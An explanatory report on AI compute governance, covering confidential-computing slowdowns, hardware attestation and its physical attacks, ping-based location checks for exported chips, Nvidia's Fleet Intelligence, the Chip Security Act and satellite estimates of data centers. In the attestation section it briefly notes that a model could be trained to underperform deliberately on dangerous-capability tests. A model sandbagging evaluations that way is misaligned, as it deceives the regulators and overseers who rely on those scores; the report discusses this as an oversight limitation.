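Two groups measured the slowdown by running the same work with the protection on and off. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports tests on a single machine with eight B200s. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a vendor in this field, so they have an interest in reporting a small slowdown, though they also publish unfavorable results. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) covers two fairly small models run on one H100 rented from Google Cloud. Wang, Waqas and Smith work for Anonym, a Mozilla company.

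| Test | Hardware | Work | Effect of protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | 4 or 8 B200s | Inference with tuned software | 1.5 to 3% less output per second |
| Asad and Grunseid | 1 B200 | Inference with unmodified software | 35 to 39% less output per second |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200s | Training in 16-bit arithmetic | Each step takes 11 to 13% longer |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200s | Training in 8-bit arithmetic | Each step takes 24% longer |
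| Wang and colleagues | 1 H100 | Inference at a fixed rate of requests | 15 to 17.5% less output per second; answers take 21 to 27% longer |

Confidential computing causes delay because it encrypts the instructions and data that pass between chips; it barely affects the arithmetic. Ordinary inference software sends the GPU a stream of small instructions for each word it produces, and Asad and Grunseid found that protection adds about 12 microseconds to each instruction. In an artificial test with about 181 instructions per step, the time per step rose from 2.6 to 6.4 milliseconds. When the software bundled the instructions, the increase shrank to 4 percent.

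Tuning cannot remove all of the performance loss. The best results in the table come from long answers. With answers of only 256 tokens, the loss on eight chips was about 14 percent even with tuned software. The loss is larger in training because the chips constantly exchange results and must encrypt every exchange. If the figure for 16-bit training held across a campus like Abilene, the operator would lose about a tenth of its computing power, worth more than $3 billion of the site's estimated capital cost.

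The true slowdown at that scale could be larger. On the system Asad and Grunseid used, confidential mode blocks direct transfers between GPUs in different machines, so the data has to go through the CPUs. They did not measure the resulting delay. A new hardware standard should make direct transfers possible again, but their equipment did not yet support it. The slowdown is therefore least certain for frontier training, which runs on thousands of machines at once and is the work developers most want to protect.

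### Who uses it

The technique is on the market, but it is hard to tell how much of the industry's computing it covers, because the sources cited here don't report what share of a company's AI work runs in confidential mode. Google Cloud rents out confidential machines with a single H100, the product that Wang and colleagues tested. NVIDIA (2025) listed support for single B200s and for groups of eight Hopper chips in its August 2025 release notes, and by June 2026 Asad and Grunseid had eight B200s working together. ANSSI cites a security assessment of Private Processing, a Meta system for WhatsApp, as an example of a real deployment.

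Leading developers probably don't yet use confidential computing for most of their frontier work. RAND places encrypted processing of weights at SL4, and in May 2025 Thiergart thought few developers had begun to work on that level. Nertney and Mandakolathur also put the limit for one protected virtual machine at eight GPUs, which is enough to run many models but far too few for a frontier training run. Such a run would have to link many protected machines.

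### When the attacker owns the machine

In 2025, researchers published the attacks WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, which defeat memory protection on server processors from Intel or AMD. All three require physical access to the machine. They show that a determined owner can read data the hardware is supposed to hide and obtain the secret keys that make an attestation believable. The TEE.fail researchers told SecurityWeek that their attack also breaks attestation for Nvidia's AI chips, because Nvidia's confidential computing relies on the server processor's protected region.

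The vendors replied that they had never promised to stop such attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that these physical attacks are out of scope, and AMD said it planned no mitigations, according to The Hacker News (2025). Nvidia aims to stop "basic physical attacks" but excludes sophisticated ones. But in December 2025, AMD did release fixes for a different flaw that also required physical access. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes the fixes as an extra layer of defense. Other flaws can be exploited without physical access. In May 2026, AMD (2026) issued patches for a group of flaws that included one open to a local administrator, whom this technology is meant to keep out.

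A developer that rents from a well-guarded provider can still benefit from confidential computing. The Hacker News reported in October 2025 that there was no evidence of anyone using TEE.fail outside the laboratory, and an attacker would have to reach the right server unobserved. Protected memory also makes it harder for remote hackers, other customers on the same machine and casually curious administrators to get at the developer's data. ANSSI recommends switching it on for those reasons, but advises customers who suspect the provider itself to choose another provider or use their own hardware in a guarded room.

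Regulators are in a weaker position than customers, because the company they want to check may own the machines, as Google and Meta do. The attestation would then depend on hardware that the company could tamper with, using as much time and equipment as it wanted. Flashbots, a research company that works on blockchain systems, points out that an attestation looks the same whether the server is in a large data center or a garage. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Mahhouk and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding evidence that the machine is in a trusted data center. This would help customers detect a machine that is somewhere else, but a regulator would still have to rely on the data center's operator.

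### Hiding the work from the provider

Confidential computing is designed to stop the provider from seeing what a customer does, but several of the oversight proposals described earlier need the provider to see more. In confidential mode, Nvidia's chips switch off their performance counters, which record details of the chip's activity, because a spy could use them to infer what the customer is doing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes proposals to adapt those same counters to measure AI training for regulators. Confidential mode also limits remote management to anonymous information about the chip's health.

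The provider still keeps its billing records, and Ansari notes that it also collects data on network layout, power draw and traffic volume. It can also disable a customer's services, as Microsoft did for a unit of Israel's defense ministry, because doing so requires no access to the memory.

The provider's inability to see what is running matters most in an investigation. On an ordinary machine, a provider with a court order could copy the memory and look for a stolen model or a program that is attacking other computers. The same copy from a confidential machine would be unreadable. Stopping the job would end the danger but also destroy the temporary keys, and with them any evidence in memory. Investigators would then depend on records from outside the machine or on whatever logs the customer had kept and agreed to hand over.

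Confidential computing affects detailed checks on a developer's training data or safety tests less than one might expect, because providers normally cannot see the customer's code and data anyway. Even without the encryption, privacy rules and contracts would limit their access.

### Attesting a single fact

The proposed solution is to have the hardware confirm one fact and keep the rest secret. In a simple version, that fact would be a finished model's score on a test. The developer and the regulator agree on a testing program, inspect its code and record its fingerprint. The program runs beside the model inside the protected region and releases only the score, with an attestation that identifies the program and the weights. The regulator can then detect whether the developer substituted an easier test, without ever receiving the weights.

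Present hardware is large enough for this, since eight B200s have about 1.5 terabytes of usable memory and could hold a one-terabyte model. Ansari nevertheless concluded in April 2026 that attestation of AI work needed more research before regulators could depend on it. Part of his reasoning was that GPU protection did not extend beyond one chip, but the eight-chip tests have since made that out of date. His concern about attackers still applies, and a developer could still train a model to underperform deliberately on tests for dangerous abilities.

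Counting the operations in a training run is harder. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose placing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a small "guarantee processor" that sees everything going in and out. These processors would exchange signed records and add up the operations that each chip spent on a model. They would then release only the answer to one question:

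C₁ + C₂ + … + Cₙ < X ?

Here Cᵢ is the number of operations on chip i, n is the number of chips and X is the legal threshold. A regulator would learn that the model is below the threshold, but not how far below it is or how the developer trained it.

The count has to combine records from many machines. In Asad and Grunseid's test, each chip performed about 550 trillion operations per second during protected training. At that speed, an eight-chip machine would take about 72 years to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, and reaching it in 100 days would take about 260 such machines. A developer could also omit from the count any training done on chips without the device, so the regulator would need another way to know which chips exist.

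Petrie and colleagues propose a design meant to address the weaknesses of today's products. Its enclosure erases the signing key if someone tampers with it, and can also permanently disable the chip. They want the whole design to be open to inspection so that rival governments would not have to trust the chip maker. Nobody has built the complete system. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but they expect early ones to compromise on security. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip controls of this kind would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years before enough chips have them.

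Until then, attested claims will be most useful to developers that want to be believed. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rates 20 ways of overseeing models in use and finds that commercial technology already supports 15 of them, assuming the company cooperates and users have limited skill. He judges none of the 20 adequate when the organization running the model has the resources of a state and wants to deceive.

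## Checking where AI chips are

A chip's signature identifies the chip but doesn't show its location. The US government wants to know both, because it has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022 and smugglers keep getting them there. The ban covers Nvidia's H100 and newer Blackwell chips, while officials can approve sales of the H20 and H200 case by case, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, can refuse a license before a sale. Once a chip is abroad, BIS has few ways to check that it stays with the approved buyer.

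### How chips reach China

An AI chip usually changes hands several times before anyone uses it, and may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) told Tavenner (2026, *Should We Track AI Chips?*) that each of these transactions is an opportunity for smugglers. US companies design most of the chips sold abroad, but factories in other countries make them, so US officers may never get a chance to intercept a diverted shipment.

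In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a US think tank, describes how chips are usually smuggled into China. A shell company or distributor in Malaysia or another third country imports the chips legally. Somebody relabels them and ships them to China, and the shell company disappears. Shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000.

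US prosecutors have brought several large cases in 2026 over AI chips allegedly sent to China. In March they indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). A week later, the Justice Department accused two Americans and a Chinese national of plotting to send China 600 Nvidia chips worth $170 million, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act*. At more than $280,000 per chip, that figure probably refers to complete servers. On 1 October, the authorities arrested a man accused of sending China more than $300 million worth of servers, using paperwork for deliveries to Malaysia and Singapore, according to El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026).

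Nobody knows how many AI chips have been smuggled into China. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated about 100,000 for 2024, with a range from tens of thousands to one million, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025). Tavenner cites an estimate of more than 450,000 for 2024 and 2025 together, enough for one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips provide about a third of China's AI computing power, and possibly most of it, according to Tom's Hardware. All such estimates depend on the share of smuggling that investigators detect, which is unknown. Feldgoise points out that it makes a big difference whether half or nine-tenths of the trade is hidden.

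Trade records give firmer but much less complete evidence. C4ADS, a nonprofit funded mostly by the US government, traced $13.4 million worth of Nvidia chips that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2022 and 2025. It also found 56 chips that Chinese universities and research institutions had bought over seven months. Its largest category is purchases through shell companies, whose owners are hard to identify.

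Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was no evidence of any chip diversion. The Korea Times' *Nvidia adds AI chip tracking, security chiefs ahead of Huang's hearings* (2026) still reported this as his position on 1 December 2026. Two days later, the Vietnamese news site CafeF ran headlines saying he had acknowledged that some chips were diverted to China.

BIS uses trade and licensing data, intelligence, tips from industry and visits to buyers to look for smuggling. US authorities have also hidden tracking devices in some shipments they considered high-risk, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). Such a device can expose a smuggling route, but it is of little use after someone unpacks the chips. Location verification is meant to allow checks to continue once the chips are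 in a data center.

### Timing a signal

Satellite navigation seems the obvious method, but GPS signals often cannot get through the walls of a data center, and they are easy to fake. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* instead favors measuring how long a chip takes to answer a message. This is much less precise than GPS but harder to fool, and IAPS considers it precise enough for export controls. It is now generally known as ping-based location verification, after the "ping", a short message that tests whether a computer responds. It works as follows:

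1. A landmark server, a trusted computer at a known location, sends the chip a new random number.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back.
3. The landmark checks the signature, which shows that this particular chip has answered, and records how long the exchange took.
4. The landmark converts the time into the greatest possible distance between itself and the chip.

The conversion is simple:

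d ≤ v × t / 2

Here d is the distance, v is the speed of the signal and t is the time for the round trip. The formula divides by two because the signal covers the distance twice.

Suppose a company has permission to use a chip in Singapore, and a landmark there receives a valid answer from the chip after a round trip of 4 milliseconds. Light travels about 300 km per millisecond, so the chip is at most 600 km away. Signals in optical fiber travel at about two-thirds of that speed, which reduces the limit to 400 km. Shenzhen, a center of the black market in chips, is about 2,600 km from Singapore. Even at the speed of light, the round trip would take about 17 milliseconds, so the chip cannot be in Shenzhen.

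The 600 km limit is the safer of the two because a smuggler could send part of the signal by radio, which travels through air at almost the speed of light. For ordinary internet traffic, even 400 km is generous, because cables take detours, equipment along the way adds delays, and the chip needs time to sign.

The random number must be new each time. If the owner could predict it, the chip could sign the answer in advance and a computer near the landmark could send it on request.

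One landmark may not be enough to show which country a chip is in. Kuala Lumpur and parts of Indonesia are also within 400 km of Singapore. If a second landmark in Kuala Lumpur receives an answer after 1 millisecond, the chip must be within 150 km of that city, so it can't be in Singapore, which is about 300 km away. Each response time limits the chip to a circle around the landmark, and the chip must be where all the circles overlap.

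### Delay, silence and stolen keys

An owner can enlarge the circle by delaying the chip's answer, but cannot shrink it by making the signal travel faster than light. A chip in Shenzhen therefore cannot appear to be in Singapore, although a delay can make a chip in Singapore appear to be almost anywhere. If the round trip takes about 133 milliseconds, the circle covers the whole Earth. AI Frontiers suggests treating a suspiciously wide range as a possible sign of tampering. Congested networks also slow down answers, so a regulator would have to repeat the test and use the fastest result.

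Because a delay may be artificial, the test can show that a chip is close to a landmark but not that it is far away. A chip that responds slowly to a landmark in Hong Kong could still be in Shenzhen. Regulators therefore need landmarks near where the chips should be. IAPS, as quoted by Transformer, estimates that this would take 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million in total. The chips would also need new firmware, which is estimated to cost less than $1 million. A demonstration with H100s used Google's cloud servers as landmarks, so regulators might be able to rent existing machines.

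Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) puts the accuracy of the ping method at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, a number it took from the news site Tech Times, which attributes it to CSET. The number describes the method in general, not a test of Nvidia's software. It corresponds to a round trip of about 0.3 milliseconds in fiber, and every additional millisecond adds 100 km. An accuracy of 20 miles is enough to tell Singapore from Shenzhen, but not to tell apart two data centers in the same city. It may not even show which country a chip is in if the chip is near a border. The Malaysian city of Johor Bahru, for example, is within 20 miles of Singapore.

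These checks depend on the chip's key staying secret. If a smuggler extracted the key, an ordinary computer in Singapore could sign the answers while the chip worked in Shenzhen, and the timing would look correct. James Petrie, a specialist in chip security at the Future of Life Institute, told AI Frontiers that the key in an Nvidia chip is very small and difficult to remove. A smuggler with 10,000 chips would also have to extract each key separately. That protection would fail if someone stole the keys from the manufacturer or found a software flaw that revealed them. Researchers have already extracted keys from Intel and AMD server processors, as described above.

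A smuggler can avoid the test much more easily by disconnecting the chips from the internet, and can still use them to train models. A chip's failure to respond is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove smuggling, because chips in legitimate data centers also stop responding when they break down or their owner puts them in storage. Chips on an isolated SL5 network couldn't respond to a landmark on the internet either, so the operator would need a landmark inside the site or a visit from an inspector.

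Investigators also need to know which chips should respond to the test. IAPS suggests combining the test with a central registry of chips. Without a registry, nobody would notice a missing response from a chip that a reseller had diverted before it reached a data center.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, its software for monitoring large numbers of GPUs. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that Nvidia had previously promoted the free software as a way for customers to view their GPUs around the world, monitor their health and check for tampering. It will now also help BIS auditors check the identity and location of exported chips.

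TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) describes a small open-source program, called an agent, that the customer installs on its servers. The agent reads data from the machines without changing anything and sends the data to a cloud service run by Nvidia. According to CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag* (2026), which relays a report from The Register, the data include power use, temperature, hardware state and configuration, and network delay.

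The software works with the Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations of chips. It supports attestation only on the last two, although Hoppers are also capable of it, so reports from Hoppers are presumably easier to falsify. This is a significant gap because many of the chips smuggled in 2024 and 2025 were probably Hoppers.

Nvidia has not explained exactly how it will establish a chip's location during an audit. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the software uses data from the server and the delay in its communications. If a trusted landmark nearby sends a new random number and times the signed answer, the delay sets an upper limit on the chip's distance from the landmark. But if the customer's server measures the delay, a dishonest customer could alter the result before sending it. According to Tech Times, as cited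 by Voltgrid News, well-resourced adversaries could make a chip appear to be in a permitted place.

Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data center GPUs, but no outsider has checked that count. Nvidia did not say how many of its GPUs are in use in total, so the share covered is unknown. The estimated number of chips smuggled in 2024 and 2025 is more than four times the number covered.

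Nvidia also gave no starting date, did not list the chips covered, and did not say what would happen to a neocloud that refused. TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities* notes that the company disclosed no penalties or enforcement procedures.

The requirement should work best on a neocloud that wants to keep buying from Nvidia, because losing access to new chips would be expensive. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, a US reseller with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that his company would adopt the software if it helped customers get approval. A shell company that plans to disappear after one order has no such incentive, and it may not present itself as a neocloud at all. Nvidia says it will also continue to visit customers' sites after delivery.

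### Inspectors and owners' certificates

Governments can also send people to look at the chips. CSET compared five kinds of checks: on-site inspections, inspections by mail, inspections by video, inventory software, and geolocation, which includes GPS and pings. It assessed whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only on-site inspections and pings met all four criteria. Every other method fell short on security, and some also did on accuracy or verifiability.

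The table compares these two methods with Fleet Intelligence and with certification by the owner, which some versions of the US bill discussed below would accept.

| Method | Evidence | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Ping | The chip signs a new number within a measured time | The owner extracts the key or disconnects the chip |
| On-site inspection | A visitor finds the chips and checks their identity | The owner moves chips before the visit or shows substitutes |
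| Owner's certification | A company confirms that all its chips are accounted for | The company lies or has lost track |
| Fleet Intelligence | Software on the customer's servers reports to Nvidia | The customer alters the data or removes the software |

Inspectors are easy to fool if they read only the labels. The Washington Examiner described a case in which the defendants allegedly set up dummy servers in a warehouse and used hair dryers to remove labels and attach them elsewhere. An inspector could prevent this by having each chip sign a number on the spot. Rehman (2026) argues in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that inspections have to be random or at very short notice, as some nuclear inspections are, because owners could otherwise move incriminating equipment before the inspectors arrive.

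To compare costs, the CSET team simulated more than 10 million scenarios and estimated how many diverted chips each method would find. On-site inspections never found more chips per dollar than pings. This suggests that the ranking does not depend on one guess about costs or smuggling, though a simulation cannot show how real smugglers would adapt. Feldgoise still recommends inspections as a supplement, particularly for following up on suspicious results. Investigators can usually learn from a visit, but not from a ping, whether a chip that doesn't respond to pings is broken, in storage or in another country.

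Owner certification is the cheapest option for a large US cloud company that runs its own data centers abroad. The company controls the building and has a lot to lose from a false certification. The same certification from a recently founded reseller would be weak evidence.

Whichever method governments choose, someone has to act on the results. BIS is short of money and staff, according to AI Frontiers and Transformer. If a million chips were monitored and one in a thousand failed to respond on a given day, BIS would have 1,000 cases to sort through. Better data would help it decide where to send its few investigators, but could also leave them with more leads than they could pursue.

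### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act on 9 May 2025 to require location checks on exported AI chips. Representatives Bill Huizenga, Bill Foster and others introduced a House version six days later. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) defines a "chip security mechanism" very broadly, as any security mechanism that relies on software, firmware, hardware or physical protection. The Commerce Department would have had 180 days after enactment to impose the requirement.

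A revised House draft of 15 July 2025 explicitly accepted periodic on-site audits or inventories, pings to a landmark server, and certification by a US-headquartered company that keeps continuous and secure control of its chips. A company could therefore comply without any electronic tracking. The draft also let Commerce approve other methods, extended the deadline to one year, and stated that the act did not direct Commerce to require location-checking hardware on the chip.

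The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 26 March 2026, a week after the Super Micro indictment. Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act* reports a 42-0 vote, while Bloomberg Government reported a voice vote. The bill would give Commerce a year to require a mechanism that allows "reliable verification of whether the product has been illegally diverted". Rehman, who has no legal training but quotes the committee's text at length, notes that audits were still one of several options from which Commerce would choose.

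The committee's version also changed what companies must report. Under the July draft, a license holder had to inform BIS if it obtained credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to another user or showed signs of tampering, so a company that never checked might have nothing to report. The committee's text requires a report whenever the mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not gone to a prohibited destination, after a reasonable time for checks and repairs. A company would therefore have to report a chip that stopped responding without explanation, even with no evidence that it had been moved.

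Commerce would have two years to assess stronger mechanisms and up to two more to require them, if it chose to. Rehman considers these deadlines far too long. He also objects that the bill allows but does not require Commerce to keep a record of every exported chip's location and user. That record would amount to the registry that IAPS recommends.

The bill then became part of the negotiations over the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* proposed a version in June 2026 that begins with an assessment of possible mechanisms, starting on the day of enactment. The Senate included a companion to the Chip Security Act in its own defense bill, according to Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations* (2026). Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November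 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that support for stricter controls grew in November after reports about Huang's relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer in Singapore that was already facing allegations over restricted chips.

On 3 December 2026, Senator Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the bill needed to enter the final defense package. The journalist Maggie Eastland reported this a day later, citing people familiar with the negotiations, who said the text had changed very little. She wrote that the act would direct Commerce to require "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism" for advanced AI chips sent abroad. The word "or" suggests that a company could comply by keeping a reliable inventory, without using pings to locate its chips.

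As of 4 December 2026, the act was not law because Congress had not passed the defense package. If the president signed the package that month with the one-year deadline intact, Commerce would have to impose the first requirements by December 2027. They would apply to chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. In practice, the requirements would not affect chips already in China, because the people who smuggled them there would be very unlikely to install the new firmware.

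### Objections from industry and from Beijing

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately answered his technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for confirmation. Still, Nvidia's decision to require Fleet Intelligence makes it harder to argue that location checks are infeasible.

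The association has a stronger case for the word "untested". Fleet Intelligence runs on the machines of customers who agreed to install it, and the demonstration with H100s showed only that the ping method can work. Neither shows how often the checks would raise false alarms across hundreds of thousands of chips, or how they would perform against a state that tried to defeat them. Feldgoise acknowledges that pings have serious limitations, but argues that they would give investigators leads and force smugglers to spend money on evasion, which could deter some of them, though nobody can know how many.

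Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that a chip's location means little without context. A chip in Singapore may be serving a US company, or it may belong to a cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. This is correct, and more accurate location data would not help, because a Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia over the internet would pass every location check. Governments therefore also need to know who the customers are, but location checks can still be useful against physical smuggling.

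The R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) objects that attaching the act to the defense bill has stifled debate, and warns that the act would create an "attack surface", meaning more points where hackers could try to break in. New firmware that answers outside messages could indeed contain flaws, but the risk depends largely on how much the firmware can do. A program that only signs numbers gives an attacker less to exploit than one that accepts commands. The July 2025 draft directed Commerce to prioritize reducing cybersecurity risks when it required stronger mechanisms.

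Nvidia's main commercial worry is that foreign customers might stop trusting it and turn to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei. In late July 2025, the Chinese government summoned Nvidia to discuss US plans for location tracking and alleged security risks in the H20, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025). Nvidia replied publicly that its chips had no kill switches or backdoors, and argued that adding either would be a bad idea.

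Supporters of the act answer that pings require neither. One of them, the advocacy group CAIS Action Fund, claims in *The Chip Security Act* that the act explicitly forbids kill switches. But the July 2025 wording states only that nothing in the act directs Commerce to require them, which is not a ban. That would do little to reassure customers who fear that a later administration might demand a kill switch. Still, some foreign buyers might gain from reliable location checks, which could make Washington more willing to allow chip sales to countries where it now fears diversion.

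A ping also reveals very little. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, told AI Frontiers that it would disclose nothing about the customer's work, or even the chip's exact position. Fleet Intelligence sends Nvidia far more, including power use, temperature and configuration. A foreign neocloud worried about surveillance would therefore have more reason to object to the software that Nvidia now requires than to the pings that its industry association has opposed.

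## Finding AI data centers from outside

Location checks work only on chips that respond. Large AI data centers are easier to find, even without their owners' help, because their buildings, power connections and cooling equipment are hard to hide. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its researchers find these sites and estimate how many chips they contain, mostly from sources anyone can consult or buy.

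### What gives a site away

The search usually starts with a news story, a company announcement or a post on social media. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, researchers looked for freshly cleared land in satellite images of the county. They found large buildings that matched a known Amazon data center in Indiana.

From above, a data center can look like a warehouse or a factory, but it has a distinctive combination of cooling units with fans, a row of backup diesel generators and a nearby electrical substation. Free images from the Sentinel-2 satellite are frequent enough to show when land was cleared and roofs were finished, but too coarse to show fans. To see the fans, researchers buy images in which each pixel covers 30 centimeters or less.

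Permits add details that satellite images can't show. Diesel generators pollute the air, so data center operators normally need an air quality permit for them. The application gives the number and power of the generators, and often the owner and the planned buildings. Tax agreements and companies' statements to investors can provide more information.

Trade data can show that chips have entered a country, but not which building they are in. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion in server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion in exports. The gap is consistent with smuggling, though two countries' trade figures can also disagree for innocent reasons. C4ADS (2026) cites $4.6 billion in imports by Megaspeed, the Nvidia customer in Singapore, between 2022 and 2025.

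### From cooling units to chips at Abilene

Almost all the electricity that computers use turns into heat, so the size of the cooling system indicates how much computing equipment a building can support:

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Satellite images of OpenAI's campus in Abilene show rows of air-cooled chillers with 24 fans each. Epoch AI converts the number of fans into cooling capacity with a statistical model based on the specifications of hundreds of products. Cooling capacity exceeds IT power, the power available to the computers and their networks, because it includes an overhead for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies.

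The researchers then compare the result with other evidence. For Abilene, they had six estimates of each building's total power, all between 139 and 190 megawatts, some from company reports and some from their own models. They settled on 147 megawatts. Epoch AI attributes 103 megawatts of that to IT equipment, a figure Crusoe had reported.

The next formula converts power into chips:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

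Each GPU in Nvidia's GB200 servers can draw about 1,200 watts. Epoch AI multiplies this by 1.53 to account for the rest of the server and by 1.14 for equipment such as network switches. Dividing 103 million watts by the result gives about 49,000 GPUs, close to the 50,000 that Epoch AI assumes for the first building. Eight such buildings would hold about 400,000 GPUs. Each GPU counts as roughly 2.5 H100s, which gives the campus total of about 1.02 million H100-equivalents.

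Epoch AI expects 80 percent of its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For one Abilene building, that would mean a range of 74 to 144 megawatts, or 35,000 to 69,000 chips. The uncertainty there is smaller, because Oracle said in September 2026 that it had delivered six buildings with 618 megawatts, or 103 megawatts each. But this mainly confirms Crusoe's number and is a weaker test of the cooling model.

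The cooling model's estimates were between 77 and 118 percent of the other figures the researchers had for comparison. They had adjusted the model using those same figures, so it may be less accurate at other sites. Mistaking one type of cooling for another can make an estimate badly wrong. The researchers initially mistook condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and calculated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size.

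Even a correct power figure is a poor guide to a data center's computing power unless the type of chip is known. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) assigns 79 megawatts to every building at a Google site in Nebraska. The first building, which opened in 2024, has the computing power of about 40,000 H100 chips, while the fifth, expected in 2028, should have that of about 400,000. When nobody has disclosed the type of chip, Epoch AI infers it from the chips the owner was buying about three months before the building opened.

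### The largest known sites

In November 2026, Epoch AI listed 96 AI data centers with a combined IT power of 15.1 gigawatts. The table shows the sites in the top five by power or computing capacity. Two entries are upper limits inferred from the rankings.

| Site | Company | IT power (megawatts) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceX | 946 | 1,112,000 |
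| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |
| Nusajaya, Malaysia | DayOne | 473 | at most 637,000 |
| Pryor (North) | Google | at most 473 | 637,000 |

The cooling method cannot measure the largest site by power, New Carlisle, because Amazon cools it directly with air and has no external cooling equipment there. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* (2026) therefore relies on permits, images and press reports. It estimates opening dates partly from a rule of thumb that a building starts operating five months after its roof is finished.

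These estimates can change considerably. Another version of Epoch AI's list puts Colossus 2 at 1,246 megawatts and 1,475,000 H100-equivalents, about a third more than in the table. Outsiders would also have trouble repeating the work exactly. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch AI publishes its method but does not explain in detail how to analyze the images.

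As of 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its survey covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent interval of 30 to 79 percent. Epoch AI concentrates on large sites that opened in 2024 or later and covers the United States best, so the capacity it misses is not necessarily hidden.

### Which countries host the chips

A government can inspect a data center on its own territory much more easily than one abroad. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins (2024), in *Compute North vs. Compute South*, therefore asked which countries host the chips. In October 2023, they checked which Nvidia chips six large US and Chinese cloud companies offered in each of their 187 cloud regions, which are groups of linked data centers. They sorted countries into three categories:

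- The "Compute North" had A100s or H100s, the chips best suited to training at the time. It consisted of the United States, China and 15 other countries.
- The "Compute South" had only the older V100, which was adequate for inference. It had 13 members, including Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia.
- The "Compute Desert" was the rest of the world, with no AI chips from these companies.

Only the United States and the Netherlands had regions with H100s. But the census counted regions rather than chips, so it treated a region with a few chips the same as one with thousands. It also left out private clusters and Google's own chips.

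The distribution of AI computing power has changed since then. Malaysia now has one of the five largest known AI data centers by power. The United Arab Emirates was in the Desert category in 2023, but by 2026 it had the Stargate project that Iran threatened. Leading developers also now train on newer chips, so having a few A100s no longer makes a country suitable for frontier training.

More recent counts do not separate training countries from inference countries. Epoch AI estimates from customs data that 72 percent of the AI computing power added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips made in China. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts 5,427 data centers in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country, but that total presumably includes many without AI chips.

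### Small and hidden sites

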